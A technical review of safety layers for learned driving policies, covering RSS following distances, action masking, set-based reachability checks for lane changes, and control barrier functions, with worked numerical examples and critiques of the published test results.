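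*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how RSS can serve as a safety layer. An unverified controller drives while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, a simple controller takes over and carries out the proper response, and the unverified controller returns only once the gap is safe by some margin. Without that margin, a car following near the threshold could switch between the two controllers many times a minute, because braking corrects small violations quickly. In the worked example, the safe distance shrinks by almost 6 metres for each 1 m/s the ego vehicle slows, so a 1-metre shortfall takes about 0.04 seconds of braking to correct.

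### What RSS promises

The induction works only if the gap shrinks continuously. When another car cuts in, the gap can drop instantly from 80 metres to 10, for example, and the ego vehicle never passes through the point where braking was sure to work. RSS therefore includes a safe sideways distance, computed in much the same way. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close in both directions, and the duty to respond depends on which distance became too short last. In a cut-in, that is the sideways distance, so the car cutting in has to stop moving across. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* explains the rule for cut-ins by noting that human drivers instinctively brake slightly to keep a safe distance from a car that is cutting in unsafely, and also steer away if a crash seems imminent.

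Other rules cover right of way and places with limited visibility. The last rule requires a driver to avoid a crash that someone else is causing, if the driver can do so without causing another.

The rules guarantee that the ego vehicle will not cause a crash of the kinds they cover, provided that the measurements are right, the ego vehicle's brakes deliver at least b after the response time, and the car ahead neither brakes harder than B nor reverses. The ego vehicle can still be hit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car with traffic on every side, which can do nothing to stop a neighbour from swerving into it. They note that a car can avoid such positions only by staying off the road. They also prove that there are no collisions on a multi-lane road if every car follows the rules, but this result has little bearing on roads shared with human drivers.

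In the cut-in from the opening section, both cars travel at 30 m/s with 10 metres between them. The safe distance at that speed is 83 metres, using the parameters of the worked example. If the new car ahead brakes hard at once, the ego vehicle will probably hit it while obeying every rule, and RSS assigns responsibility to the driver who cut in. Krasowski and colleagues call this "legal safety" and distinguish it from the absence of collisions. It is a sensible standard for liability, but it does not establish the crash rate, which a passenger may reasonably want to know as well.

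### A safe distance built into the policy

Two research groups have combined learned policies with close relatives of the RSS distance. Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024), in *SECRM-2D*, build the distance into the policy. They start from the principle that a car must be able to stop if the one ahead brakes as hard as it can, and they reject thresholds on time to collision as ad hoc and too weak for the worst case. Unlike the RSS formula, theirs adds 2 metres of space between the stopped cars and omits the allowance for unplanned acceleration, because the program itself sets the speed for the next step. With their reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the braking rates of the worked example, the gap at 20 m/s is 29 metres.

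At each step, the program solves the formula for the highest safe speed and uses it to calculate the highest safe acceleration. The policy outputs a number from −3 to 3, which the program scales to the range between full braking and that limit. The policy therefore cannot select an unsafe acceleration, so no override is needed. Lane changes must leave a safe gap to both the car ahead and the car behind in the new lane.

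Shi and colleagues tested SECRM-2D in SUMO, a traffic simulator. On a loop road, it never crashed, while an earlier reinforcement-learning policy with a safety term in its reward crashed in 3% of runs in normal traffic, 7% in heavy traffic and 21% when other cars braked hard. On a model of a motorway interchange near Toronto, they forced the car to stay behind braking traffic. SECRM-2D again had no crashes, while the earlier policy crashed in 24% of runs, a second learned baseline in 17%, and two conventional driving models in 6% and 12%.

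These results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The paper gives percentages without the number of test runs, so readers cannot work out how high the true crash rate might be. In the motorway test, the cars ahead braked at only 3 m/s², far from a worst case. The conventional model that crashed in 12% of runs follows the car ahead at the highest safe speed given by the same formula, so something other than the distance must explain part of the gap between 12% and zero. It may be the simulator's own rules for mandatory lane changes, which the conventional model used and SECRM-2D did not, but the paper doesn't say.

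Shi and colleagues claim the absence of crashes only "given accurate estimates of reaction times and braking rates", which is a strict condition. If the two cars brake equally hard, the formula allows a gap of 4.5 metres at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the formula uses 6 m/s² for both cars but the car ahead brakes at 6.6 m/s², that car stops 4.7 metres sooner than expected, which exceeds the 2-metre margin.

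### A safe distance that removes actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, June 2026) uses a safe distance that Rizaldi and Althoff proposed in 2015. The policy chooses among "faster", "slower", "idle" and a lane change. The program checks the distance to four cars (ahead and behind, in the current lane and the next one) and looks up in a table which actions are safe. If the main network proposes a forbidden action, another network, trained without that action, chooses among the rest, which has the effect of action masking. There are 11 networks in all, one for each set of two, three or four actions.

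They tested the framework in the driving simulator CARLA against several alternatives. In the harder test, cars in the next lane sometimes cut in at close range. The table gives the share of two-lane episodes that ended without a collision.

| Method | Ordinary traffic | Forced cut-ins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned policy with no safety check | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Safety as a soft constraint in training | 96.9% | 37.9% |
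| Rule-based driver takes over | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| Safe-distance check, one network | 100% | 38.0% |
| Same check, with better lane rules | 100% | 87.5% |
| Full framework | 100% | 92.9% |

In ordinary traffic, the distance check was enough to prevent all collisions, since the two simpler methods that used it also had none. With forced cut-ins, most of the improvement came from the lane rules, which count a car straddling the line as being in both lanes. The rest of the framework, including the extra networks, added about 5 points.

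On a three-lane road, the framework had no collisions in 1,000 episodes of ordinary traffic and a 13.4% collision rate in 1,000 episodes with forced cut-ins. By the rule of three, the true collision rate in ordinary traffic could still be as high as 0.3%. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes "collision-free behavior during both training and deployment".

No following distance can guarantee safety when another car cuts in at close range, and RSS would not hold the ego vehicle responsible for most of these crashes. But the table of safe actions, unlike RSS, treats a car close behind as a reason not to slow down. When the cars ahead and behind are both too close and the next lane is blocked, the table lists "idle" as the only safe action, so the ego vehicle holds its speed towards the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned about this contradiction. Under RSS, the ego vehicle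 would brake, and the car behind would be responsible for keeping a safe distance.

Both experiments also gave the safety check perfect information about brakes or positions. Yan and colleagues read the exact state of every car from the simulator. They limited the ego vehicle to 10 m/s (36 km/h), among cars that mostly started at 5 to 6 m/s. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so tests at a quarter or a third of motorway speed cover few of the cases where a safe distance is hard to keep.

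### Friction, brakes and sensors

Koopman and colleagues examined how the formula works on real roads. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed co-author Weast, so this criticism comes from people who wanted RSS to succeed. They computed the safe gap for two cars at 25 m/s under different braking abilities. If the ego vehicle can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is 9.8 m/s²) and the car ahead at no more than 1 g, the gap is 40.5 metres. If the ego vehicle is on ice and may get only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 metres. Across all the conditions in their table, the gap ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres, so a car that always allowed for the worst case would be useless on a dry day.

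A difference in grip between the two cars is more dangerous than low grip that affects both. In the earlier example, the cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 24 metres, and the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking rate is 6 m/s². If rain limits both cars to 4 m/s², the required gap is 18 metres, so the ego vehicle is still safe. But if only the ego vehicle drops to 4 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it at about 12 m/s (45 km/h). Koopman and colleagues give a plausible example in which the car ahead brakes in a cleared tyre track while the one behind, slightly to the side, has its wheels on ice. Worn or overheated brakes can have the same effect, as can a downhill slope that begins between the two cars.

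The car ahead may also violate the assumptions about its behaviour. It can hit a boulder and stop faster than any brakes allow, or swerve to reveal a stationary car. With the 43-metre gap of the worked example, a stationary car 10 metres beyond the one that swerves is about 58 metres from the ego vehicle, which needs 68 metres to stop at its guaranteed braking rate.

Sensor errors directly affect the safety check. Overestimating the speed of the car ahead by 1 m/s shortens the computed safe distance by 2.6 metres, and an error in the measured gap changes the margin by the same amount as the error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond that developers can validate sensing separately on recorded data, and that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough with independent, redundant sensors. That depends on the sensors not failing together. Koopman and colleagues are less hopeful, because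 a run of bad readings always has a non-zero probability and a braking car has little time to average them out. The proof also assumes that the car brakes as the layer requests, which it failed to do in at least one real test.

Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph, and to prove a safe distance for the worst case within each. The car estimates which region it is in and applies that distance. Near freezing, for example, it would switch to a cautious region before reaching a bridge. This allows much shorter gaps in good conditions while keeping each proof valid. As they acknowledge, it moves the uncertainty into the choice of region rather than removing it. If the car fails to notice ice, it applies a distance that was proved safe only for better grip. I don't think this problem is specific to their scheme,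 since any braking rule has to assume some level of grip.

### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the parameters trade safety against usefulness, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. The ego vehicle cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake, so it has to assume a limit. A high limit makes the proof apply more often but leads to timid driving. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends assuming a reasonable limit on the grounds that people also assume the car ahead won't brake like a race car. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, calls its values "only suggestions and open for discussion".

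The industry's main response is IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022. It lists the assumptions a safety model has to consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard a car ahead may brake. It does not set values for these assumptions, so two cars can both follow the standard and keep very different following distances.

One way to choose the RSS parameters is to match local custom. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, a rule called "halber Tacho" (half the speedometer). *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets the guaranteed braking at 6 m/s² so that RSS roughly matches this rule, with a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s². At 100 km/h the formula then gives 48 metres, close to the rule's 50. With guaranteed braking of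 4 m/s² it would give 88 metres, so the custom is safe in the RSS sense only for a car with good brakes on a good road. The study used the RSS distance to identify dangerous moments in drone recordings of German motorways, and found that some drivers kept less than this distance.

*Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, a study by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), found that the share of cars following closely rises in proportion to how much of the road's capacity is in use. However, distances and speeds at places with many accidents attributed to close following were no different from those at comparison sites. Close following is dangerous if the car ahead brakes hard, but it does not by itself explain where crashes happen.

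In practice, other drivers will move into a 43-metre gap ahead of a car with an RSS layer. If one moves in 10 metres ahead at the same 20 m/s, and the layer applies only the following-distance rule, the ego vehicle has to brake at 4 m/s² for about 1.4 seconds, slowing to roughly 14 m/s, before the gap is safe again. The driver behind may not expect this. Long gaps also reduce road capacity. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,500 cars an hour with guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and about 2,500 with 6 m/s².

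## Verified escape manoeuvres: lane changing with set-based prediction

A following distance protects a car from the vehicle in front, but a lane change puts the car among several vehicles, any of which may brake, accelerate or change lanes too. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) describe a safety layer for lane changes developed at the Technical University of Munich. The layer computes every position that the other vehicles could lawfully reach in the next few seconds and restricts the policy to manoeuvres that stay clear of those positions.

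Reachability analysis computes everything that a system could do from a given start. Applied to other road users, it is called set-based prediction. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, used it to check a car's plans during test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The check runs while the car drives so that it has to deal only with the current situation. As Krasowski (2024) explains in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, verifying a learned policy in advance would mean covering every traffic situation it could meet, and starting again after each update to the policy.

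### Where the other cars could be

The prediction comes from an open-source program that Koschi and Althoff describe in *SPOT*. The program assumes that a car's acceleration in any direction cannot exceed a, so after t seconds the car's centre must lie inside a circle of radius ½·a·t² around the point it would have reached at constant velocity. The program then adds the car's length and width. Koschi and Althoff set a to 8 m/s², which corresponds to a good, dry road.

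Suppose a plan moves the ego vehicle into the next lane at a constant 30 m/s. A car 4.8 metres long is 30 metres ahead in that lane, travelling at 25 m/s. The table shows positions under this plan, in metres from the ego vehicle's front bumper at the start.

| Time | Length of road the other car could occupy | Rear end of that stretch | Ego vehicle's front | Clearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
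| 0 s | 4.8 m | 30 | 0 | 30 m |
| 0.5 s | 6.8 m | 41.5 | 15 | 26.5 m |
| 1 s | 12.8 m | 51 | 30 | 21 m |
| 1.5 s | 22.8 m | 58.5 | 45 | 13.5 m |
| 2 s | 36.8 m | 64 | 60 | 4 m |
| 2.5 s | 54.8 m | 67.5 | 75 | none: the sets overlap |

The sets first touch after about 2.2 seconds, so this plan fails the check. The time to collision at the start is 6 seconds, and none of the cut-offs in the opening section would have stopped the manoeuvre. The set-based check is stricter because it also covers the case where the other car brakes as hard as it can.

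The circle alone would make driving impossible, because every car in the next lane would block the ego vehicle's own lane almost at once. Two cars side by side, each 2 metres wide in lanes 3.75 metres wide, are 1.75 metres apart, and a car accelerating sideways at 8 m/s² crosses that gap in about 0.7 seconds. SPOT therefore trims the circle with two further sets. The first limits how far a car can travel along the lanes open to it, given its engine power, the speed limit plus an allowance for speeding, and the ban on reversing. The second removes places that a car could reach only by cutting in dangerously close to the ego vehicle, which traffic law forbids.

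To keep the prediction cautious, Koschi and Althoff remove only the smallest area that the law clearly rules out. They compute it with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, compared with about 1 second for a human driver. The full calculation for one vehicle over a 3-second horizon took 0.012 to 0.025 seconds in their city example.

The sets grow with the square of time, so the method suits short plans. According to Faszination Forschung's *Looking into the Future*, the group's software predicts three to six seconds ahead. In the example, the other car could be anywhere on a 77-metre stretch of road after three seconds if only the physical limit constrained it.

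### From sets to permitted actions

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff's policy has three ordinary actions: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, or continue in the current one. Its inputs are the distances and relative speeds of up to six surrounding vehicles within 150 metres, the controlled vehicle's speed and acceleration, and the position of its goal.

Before the policy chooses, the layer turns each action into motions lasting up to 2.7 seconds, or 2 seconds for a lane change. It discards motions that the car could not physically follow. It adds full braking to the end of each motion, which the car never carries out, to show that the car could still stop safely when the plan runs out. An action counts as safe only if, in every time interval, the space the car would occupy does not intersect the space that others could occupy, and the plan ends in a state from which the car can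 stay safe indefinitely.

The threshold is therefore a yes-or-no test with no distance to tune. Its result depends on the assumed physical limits. With a maximum acceleration of 11.5 m/s² instead of 8, the sets in the table would touch after 1.9 seconds instead of 2.2.

The results form a list of ones and zeros, the action mask. The policy adds random noise to its network's score for each action, for exploration, and picks the action with the highest total. A zero in the mask sets an action's total to minus infinity, so the policy can never pick it. This is action masking in the strict sense, one of the three methods that Krasowski and colleagues benchmark in their survey. If no ordinary action passes, the layer switches to an adaptive cruise control, separately proven safe, that keeps the car in its lane at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

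### Why the guarantee carries forward

A plan that avoids collisions for 2.7 seconds may still end in a state where a crash is unavoidable. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff address this with a recursive definition: a state is safe if a collision-free path leads from it to another safe state. The recursion ends at a standstill behind a stopped vehicle. Working backwards from there gives the "invariably safe set", which contains every state from which the car can reach that standstill without touching an occupancy set. Computing the whole set is too slow, so they use a subset that is quick to check, made up of states that leave enough distance to brake behind the vehicle ahead or swerve into a free lane.

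The same reasoning works forwards while the car drives. Suppose the car makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds, and each plan consists of 0.4 seconds of the policy's chosen actions followed by an escape manoeuvre. While the car drives the first part, the safety layer tries to verify the next plan. If it succeeds, the new plan replaces the old one. If it fails, the car carries out the escape from the old plan, which the layer has already checked against everything other road users could lawfully do. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which applies the idea to hidden road users, reduces the argument to two conditions, that the car starts with a safe plan and that the predicted sets are never too small.

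Short commitments also make the layer less restrictive. In the example, the gap is 30 metres, and holding 30 m/s for 2.5 seconds fails. If the other car can brake equally hard, holding that speed for 0.4 seconds and then braking at 8 m/s² requires a gap of 29.2 metres, so it passes.

After those 0.4 seconds, even if the other car has held its speed, the gap is 28 metres and the same plan no longer passes, so the ego vehicle must brake. One cycle of full braking slows it to 26.8 m/s, when it needs only about 17 metres and the gap is almost 27. This would be a false alarm, since the other car did nothing unusual, but accepting such alarms avoids ever having to guess what that car will do.

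The argument does not depend on how the policy works. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, tested the principle on a BMW 7-series without reinforcement learning. In some runs, the intended motion was random steering and acceleration. Their layer computes the last moment at which an escape is still possible and starts the escape then, because designers usually want a safety system to intervene as late as possible. They exclude machine learning from the escape planner because it has to meet strict deadlines and be open to audit. *SanDRA* (2025) applied reachability analysis to driving decisions made by a large language model.

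### The lane-changing tests

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff trained and tested their agents on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They cut 5.1 hours of traffic into scenes of about 12.5 seconds, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. In each scene they removed one recorded car, and the agent had to get from that car's first position to its last. They trained the agents with PPO, using two kinds of network, a plain one and one with a memory of earlier steps.

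Without the layer, the two agents caused collisions in 0.8% and 1.3% of test scenes and reached the goal in 97% and 95%. With it, neither agent caused a collision, but they reached the goal in only 75% and 88% of scenes. Agents trained without the layer reached the goal in 87% of scenes once the layer was switched on, so most of the drop comes from the manoeuvres the layer forbids rather than from poorer learning.

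The researchers counted only collisions that the ego vehicle caused. The other cars replay their recordings and cannot react to the ego vehicle, so they may hit it from behind. Leaving out these collisions is reasonable, because a real driver would often have braked. But it means the test cannot show whether the layer's own braking would cause rear-end crashes in real traffic.

The scenes were also a fairly easy test of lane changing. The trained agents changed lanes about once in five scenes, and the human drivers about once in ten. The paper does not give the number of test scenes, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the collision rate from the zero collisions observed, and the case for this layer rests mainly on the proof.

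With the safety layer, an average training step took about 49 times as long (5.46 seconds instead of 0.112), because the layer has to generate and check motions for every action, not only the chosen one. The whole training took about 16 times as long, since agents with the layer needed one million steps instead of three million.

### Traffic rules, junctions and continuous control

The group extended the method in three ways. In *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, Wang (2022) wrote traffic rules directly into limits on acceleration and steering. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff used masking at city junctions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff applied full reachability analysis to a policy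 that outputs whole trajectories. All three used PPO. Each pair in the table gives the figure for the agent without the layer, followed by the figure for the agent trained and tested with it.

| Layer and test data | Collisions | Goals reached | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic rules, highD | 3.1% / 0 | 83% / 93% | not reported |
| Traffic rules, SUMO simulator | 0.9% / 0 | 88% / 69% | not reported |
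| City junctions, inD | 1.4–7.2% / 0 | 44–75% / 25–30% | about 24 hours for 500,000 training steps |
| Online reachability, highD | none caused in training with the layer | shown only as a curve | 0.47 s per check |

Wang's layer changes the policy's acceleration and steering as little as possible instead of masking whole manoeuvres. The traffic rules require a safe distance to the car ahead, and to the cars in front and behind in any lane the ego vehicle enters. The layer also tries to keep a safe distance from the car behind, which the law does not require.

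When another driver cuts in illegally, the layer may be unable to satisfy every rule at once. It then allows the ego vehicle to come closer than the safe distance to the car behind, but still requires it to avoid a collision. If the ego vehicle cannot restore the safe distance ahead within a single step of 0.04 seconds, the layer allows more time but keeps the recovery as fast as possible. This avoids the contradiction in the highway framework of Yan and colleagues, where a car close behind could prevent the ego vehicle from slowing down.

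Wang cut 16.5 hours of highD into 3,000 scenes of 40 seconds and kept 30% for testing. There were no collisions in these 900 scenes, which puts the upper limit on the collision rate at about 0.3%. On the recordings, the agent with the layer reached its goal more often than the one without it. In SUMO, where the other cars react, it reached its goal much less often than the one without it, although an extra penalty for needing correction raised its success rate from 69% to 82%. The 2020 lane-changing agent, retested on these longer recordings, again had no collisions and reached 86% of its goals.

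The method is weakest in its treatment of cars that merge illegally. Wang assumes a bound on their sideways movement and concedes that it "is not formally correct". Wang argues that the method still ensures legal safety, because the bound applies only to drivers who are already breaking the law.

The urban study used about 4,800 scenes from three junctions in inD, a dataset of drone recordings from Aachen. The policy chooses a lane, a direction and one of seven accelerations, which gives 63 ordinary actions. There is also one fail-safe action. For each approaching vehicle, the layer finds the area where that vehicle's possible routes cross the ego vehicle's lane and computes the earliest time the vehicle could reach it. The layer bars the ego vehicle from the area from that time on.

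At a junction, the layer verifies two escape manoeuvres. The car can either brake fully to a standstill, or accelerate fully until it has left the junction and then brake. The second option is included because braking immediately could leave the car stopped in the middle of the junction, where it would block other traffic.

With the full layer, the agents caused no collisions in roughly 1,450 test scenes, which puts the upper limit on the rate of collisions they cause at about 0.2%. But they reached only 25% to 30% of their goals. Krasowski and colleagues also tested the layer's two checks separately. With only the lane check, agents reached 55% to 76% of their goals and caused collisions in 1.9% to 4.6% of scenes. With only the junction check, they reached 30% to 52% and caused collisions in 2.4% to 4.9%. Most of the lost progress came from the junction check.

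The likely reason is that the layer did not account for traffic lights or priority signs. It kept the ego vehicle out of the junction whenever another car could physically enter. The researchers left out a fourth, more complex junction because the car mostly stopped there and never reached its goal. They also removed all pedestrians and cyclists. A car that waits at a junction until nobody else could possibly arrive meets the proof's definition of safety, but passengers would not accept it.

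**Online reachability.** Wang and Althoff's layer predicts the set of positions each of the other cars could occupy, computes the space that the ego vehicle can reach without entering those sets, and moves the policy's trajectory to the nearest safe one within that space. In their example, a simpler worst-case prediction, in which every car ahead brakes hard in its own lane, was adequate over 0.4 seconds. Over one second, it missed another car's lane change, which the set-based prediction included.

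The average check took 473 milliseconds, including 185 to predict the other cars' motion. The car is supposed to replan every 400 milliseconds, so the average check is too slow, although the paper's conclusion describes the guarantees as real-time. This delay is not a problem in simulation, because the simulator can pause until the check finishes. Wang and Althoff expect the program to run faster without its Python interfaces, and the gap is small enough that this could plausibly close it.

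### When an assumption fails

All of these layers, like the one in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020), guarantee only legal safety. The guarantee depends on a correct model of the vehicles, bounded sensor errors, lawful behaviour by others and a safe starting state.

The vehicle model matters most at short distances. In the 2020 lane-changing study, all vehicles can brake at up to 11.5 m/s² and the ego vehicle reacts within 0.32 seconds. At equal speeds the braking terms cancel, so the safe distance at 30 m/s is only 9.6 metres. The 10-metre cut-in from the opening section therefore counts as safe, whereas RSS with the earlier parameters requires 83 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes at only 8 m/s², the value Koschi and Althoff assume for a good dry road, they collide after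 2.2 seconds at a closing speed of about 7 m/s.

The study uses the same limit for what other cars might do and for the ego vehicle's own brakes, so a high value is cautious about the other cars but optimistic about the brakes. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty of choosing limits, since limits that are too large leave no room to drive and limits that are too small produce sets that real cars can leave. They recommend comparing the model with recorded behaviour to make sure that the sets contain it.

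The prediction starts from a set slightly enlarged to cover assumed sensor errors, so errors within those bounds are harmless. Wang and Althoff allow for 0.1 metres in position and 0.1 m/s in speed. If the other car in the worked example is actually 1 m/s slower than measured, the error exceeds this allowance, and the car's true set lies 2 metres further back after two seconds, which uses up half of the remaining clearance. If the sensors miss a car altogether, the method predicts no set for it. For areas beyond the sensors' range, Pek and Althoff assume a stationary obstacle at the edge of the field of view, so that the ego vehicle can always stop within the distance its sensors cover.

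When a driver breaks a traffic law, SPOT stops assuming that the vehicle will obey that law. If a car reverses, its predicted set grows backwards. If a car enters a lane against the direction of travel, the prediction no longer excludes such lanes. But SPOT can react only after it has observed the violation, and by then the ego vehicle may be halfway through a plan that relied on the old assumption. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* addresses this problem for manoeuvres such as overtaking. Its method identifies the stretch of a plan in which a broken assumption could leave the car without an escape, and shortens that stretch before the car sets off.

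Ordinary traffic most visibly violates the assumption of a safe starting state. Wang and Althoff first ran their layer with random actions on 2,816 motorway scenes. In 16.5% of them, the layer could not find a safe plan along the road even from a human driver's recorded starting position. Some of these scenes may have had an escape that the layer's simplified sets left out. Wang and Althoff removed the failed scenes before training, and the urban study also excluded unsafe starts.

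In another 11.5% of the scenes, a different vehicle caused a collision. Random driving among cars that cannot react inflates that figure, but a record of "no collisions caused" can still leave out many crashes. Nobody can remove the scenes with unsafe starts on a real road, because an illegal cut-in can put the car in an unsafe state at any time. The guarantee then resumes only after the layer has restored a safe distance.

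## Correcting the action instead of replacing it: barrier functions and projection

When a policy outputs slightly too much acceleration, full braking corrects more than necessary. Wang's traffic-rule layer made smaller corrections by using a control barrier function, one of the most common tools for action projection. In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, Hegde and Bouroche (2025) use the same tool for motorway merging by connected cars, which share their positions and speeds with one another.

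### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

A control barrier function, h, gives every state a safety margin, which is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. At each control step, the layer accepts only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

where η is a constant between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the margin may lose at most a tenth of its value in one step, so it can approach zero but never cross it. A small η makes the car ease off early, while η = 1 lets it use up the whole margin at once.

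The definition also requires that in every safe state, at least one action satisfies the condition. This is hard to prove for a car with limited braking. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) points out that engineers often skip the proof and use a function that is strictly only a "candidate" barrier function.

Hegde and Bouroche's margin is the gap to the car ahead minus a required gap, which is half a second of travel plus a small buffer:

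h = d − (0.5·v + buffer)

The time headway is set to 0.5 seconds because connected cars are expected to follow more closely than other cars. The required gap grows if the car speeds up during a step, and the buffer covers that increase. With a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² and 15 steps a second, the buffer is 0.17 metres.

An extra 1 m/s² of acceleration moves the car only 2 millimetres further in a single step of a fifteenth of a second, so it has almost no effect on the gap within that step. The layer therefore sets a target speed for the next step and calculates the acceleration needed to reach it.

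Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 11 metres, and the ego vehicle's controller requests +3 m/s².

- The required gap is 0.5 × 20 + 0.17 = 10.17 metres, so the margin is 0.83 metres.
- Hegde and Bouroche set η to 0.0325, so the gap may shrink by 0.0325 × 0.83 metres, or 2.7 centimetres, in this step.
- The layer assumes the worst about the car ahead. If that car brakes at 5 m/s², it slows to 19.67 m/s and covers 1.311 metres.
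- The ego vehicle may therefore cover 1.338 metres, which means a speed of 20.07 m/s and an acceleration of 1.1 m/s².

The car accelerates at 1.1 m/s² instead of 3. A request below 1.1 would have passed unchanged. (The paper's printed equation for the car's position leaves out the length of the time step. The calculation above restores it. If the software left it out too, the rule would be 15 times as strict.)

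Hegde and Bouroche call the shield a hybrid because it projects the speed but replaces the steering. A lane change may begin only if the margins to the cars ahead and behind in the new lane pass the same kind of test. If the test fails during the lane change, the car steers back to the middle of its old lane.

The learned policy chooses one of five manoeuvres, such as "left" or "speed up", five times a second. An ordinary controller converts the choice into acceleration and steering values, which the shield then checks. Checking the values after this conversion avoids a mismatch between the action checked and the action executed, which is one possible cause of Mirzarazi's logged crash.

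### The merging experiment

Hegde and Bouroche tested the shield in a modified version of highway-env, on a motorway with a 100-metre merging section. Every car ran the same learned policy. The researchers trained this policy with and without the shield, for 20,000 episodes from each of three random seeds, and then ran the best policies for 100 episodes. The table gives average crash counts and speeds.

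| Traffic | Crashes without shield | Crashes with shield | Speed without shield | Speed with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light (2–6 cars) | 6.3 | 0 | 27.7 m/s | 28.4 m/s |
| Moderate (4–8 cars) | 5 | 0 | 27.3 m/s | 26.5 m/s |

The shield prevented the crashes and barely reduced speed. Zero crashes in 100 episodes is weak evidence on its own, but the training record is much stronger. After every 200 training episodes, Hegde and Bouroche ran 20 test episodes and recorded the shortest headway of any car at any step. This gave about 6,000 test episodes in moderate traffic over the three seeds. Headway never fell below 0.5 seconds with the shield, but it often did without the shield and was sometimes negative, which is how the simulator records a collision. By the rule of three, the crash rate with the shield in these conditions is probably below 0.05%.

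The conditions were favourable, though. Every car ran the shield, had exact data on its neighbours' states and received their messages without delay. The shield also predicted motion with the same simple vehicle model that moved the simulated cars, so its predictions had no model error. Hegde and Bouroche left out traffic of more than eight cars because it might offer too few chances for a safe lane change. They don't report how often the shield intervened.

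Keeping a headway of 0.5 seconds until the car ahead brakes also doesn't guarantee that the ego vehicle can stop without hitting it. At 30 m/s, that headway is a gap of only 15 metres, far less than Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires. If the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s² and the ego vehicle can manage only 5 m/s², the ego vehicle needs a gap of 26 metres to avoid a collision, even with no reaction time.

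### When the brakes cannot deliver the correction

The rule covers only the next step, but a car needs many steps to stop. Xu and colleagues describe a car approaching a stationary one. While the margin is large, the car may keep its speed, because the rule lets the margin shrink by more than the distance the car covers in a step. By the time the rule requires braking, the car may no longer be able to stop.

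Hegde and Bouroche's settings show the problem. At 15 steps a second, η = 0.0325 limits the closing speed to 0.49 m/s for each metre of margin. A car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary one reaches this limit when the margin is 62 metres and the gap is 77 metres. The rule then requires more than twice the car's maximum braking of 5 m/s². Even at maximum braking, the car needs 90 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary car at about 11 m/s.

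A smaller η would reduce the braking demand but make the car slow down earlier. To keep the demand within 5 m/s² in this example, η would have to be about 0.011, and the car would begin to slow almost 200 metres from the obstacle, more than twice its stopping distance. Hegde and Bouroche chose η by binary search, looking for a value that kept the cars within the rule and made the corrections smooth. That is a sensible way to tune a controller, but the result depends on the simulated situations, in which every car was moving and started 50 metres from the next.

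Sometimes no speed within the car's limits satisfies the rule. For these cases, Hegde and Bouroche add a slack variable, which lets the program break the rule by adding a large penalty to the quantity it minimises. The program can then still return a speed, but the guarantee does not hold for that step. The headway record suggests that this rarely or never mattered in the merging test. However, the paper does not prove that a valid correction always exists, so its "safety guarantee" is better read as an observation about these simulations.

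Xu and colleagues solve this problem by calculating the barrier function from a prediction of the cars' motion. At each step, their filter predicts what would happen if every car braked fully along its route until it stopped. The smallest margin at any point in that prediction, B, replaces h in the rule. If the cars do brake fully, they follow the prediction, so the smallest remaining margin cannot be lower than before. Full braking therefore always satisfies the rule, provided that the cars start from a state in which it would have kept them safe. The escape manoeuvres of the previous section work on the same principle, but here the car keeps the policy's action if it satisfies the rule, and otherwise makes a small correction where that is enough.

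### Two corrections at once

Conflicting constraints can also leave the layer without a valid action. In the highway framework of Yan and colleagues, for example, the car may need to brake for the car ahead when braking would violate the margin to the car behind. Hegde and Bouroche avoid this conflict when the car stays in its lane, because their speed correction is based only on the car ahead. In Xu and colleagues' design, full braking satisfies the constraints for every car and both lane edges at once, so these constraints cannot conflict.

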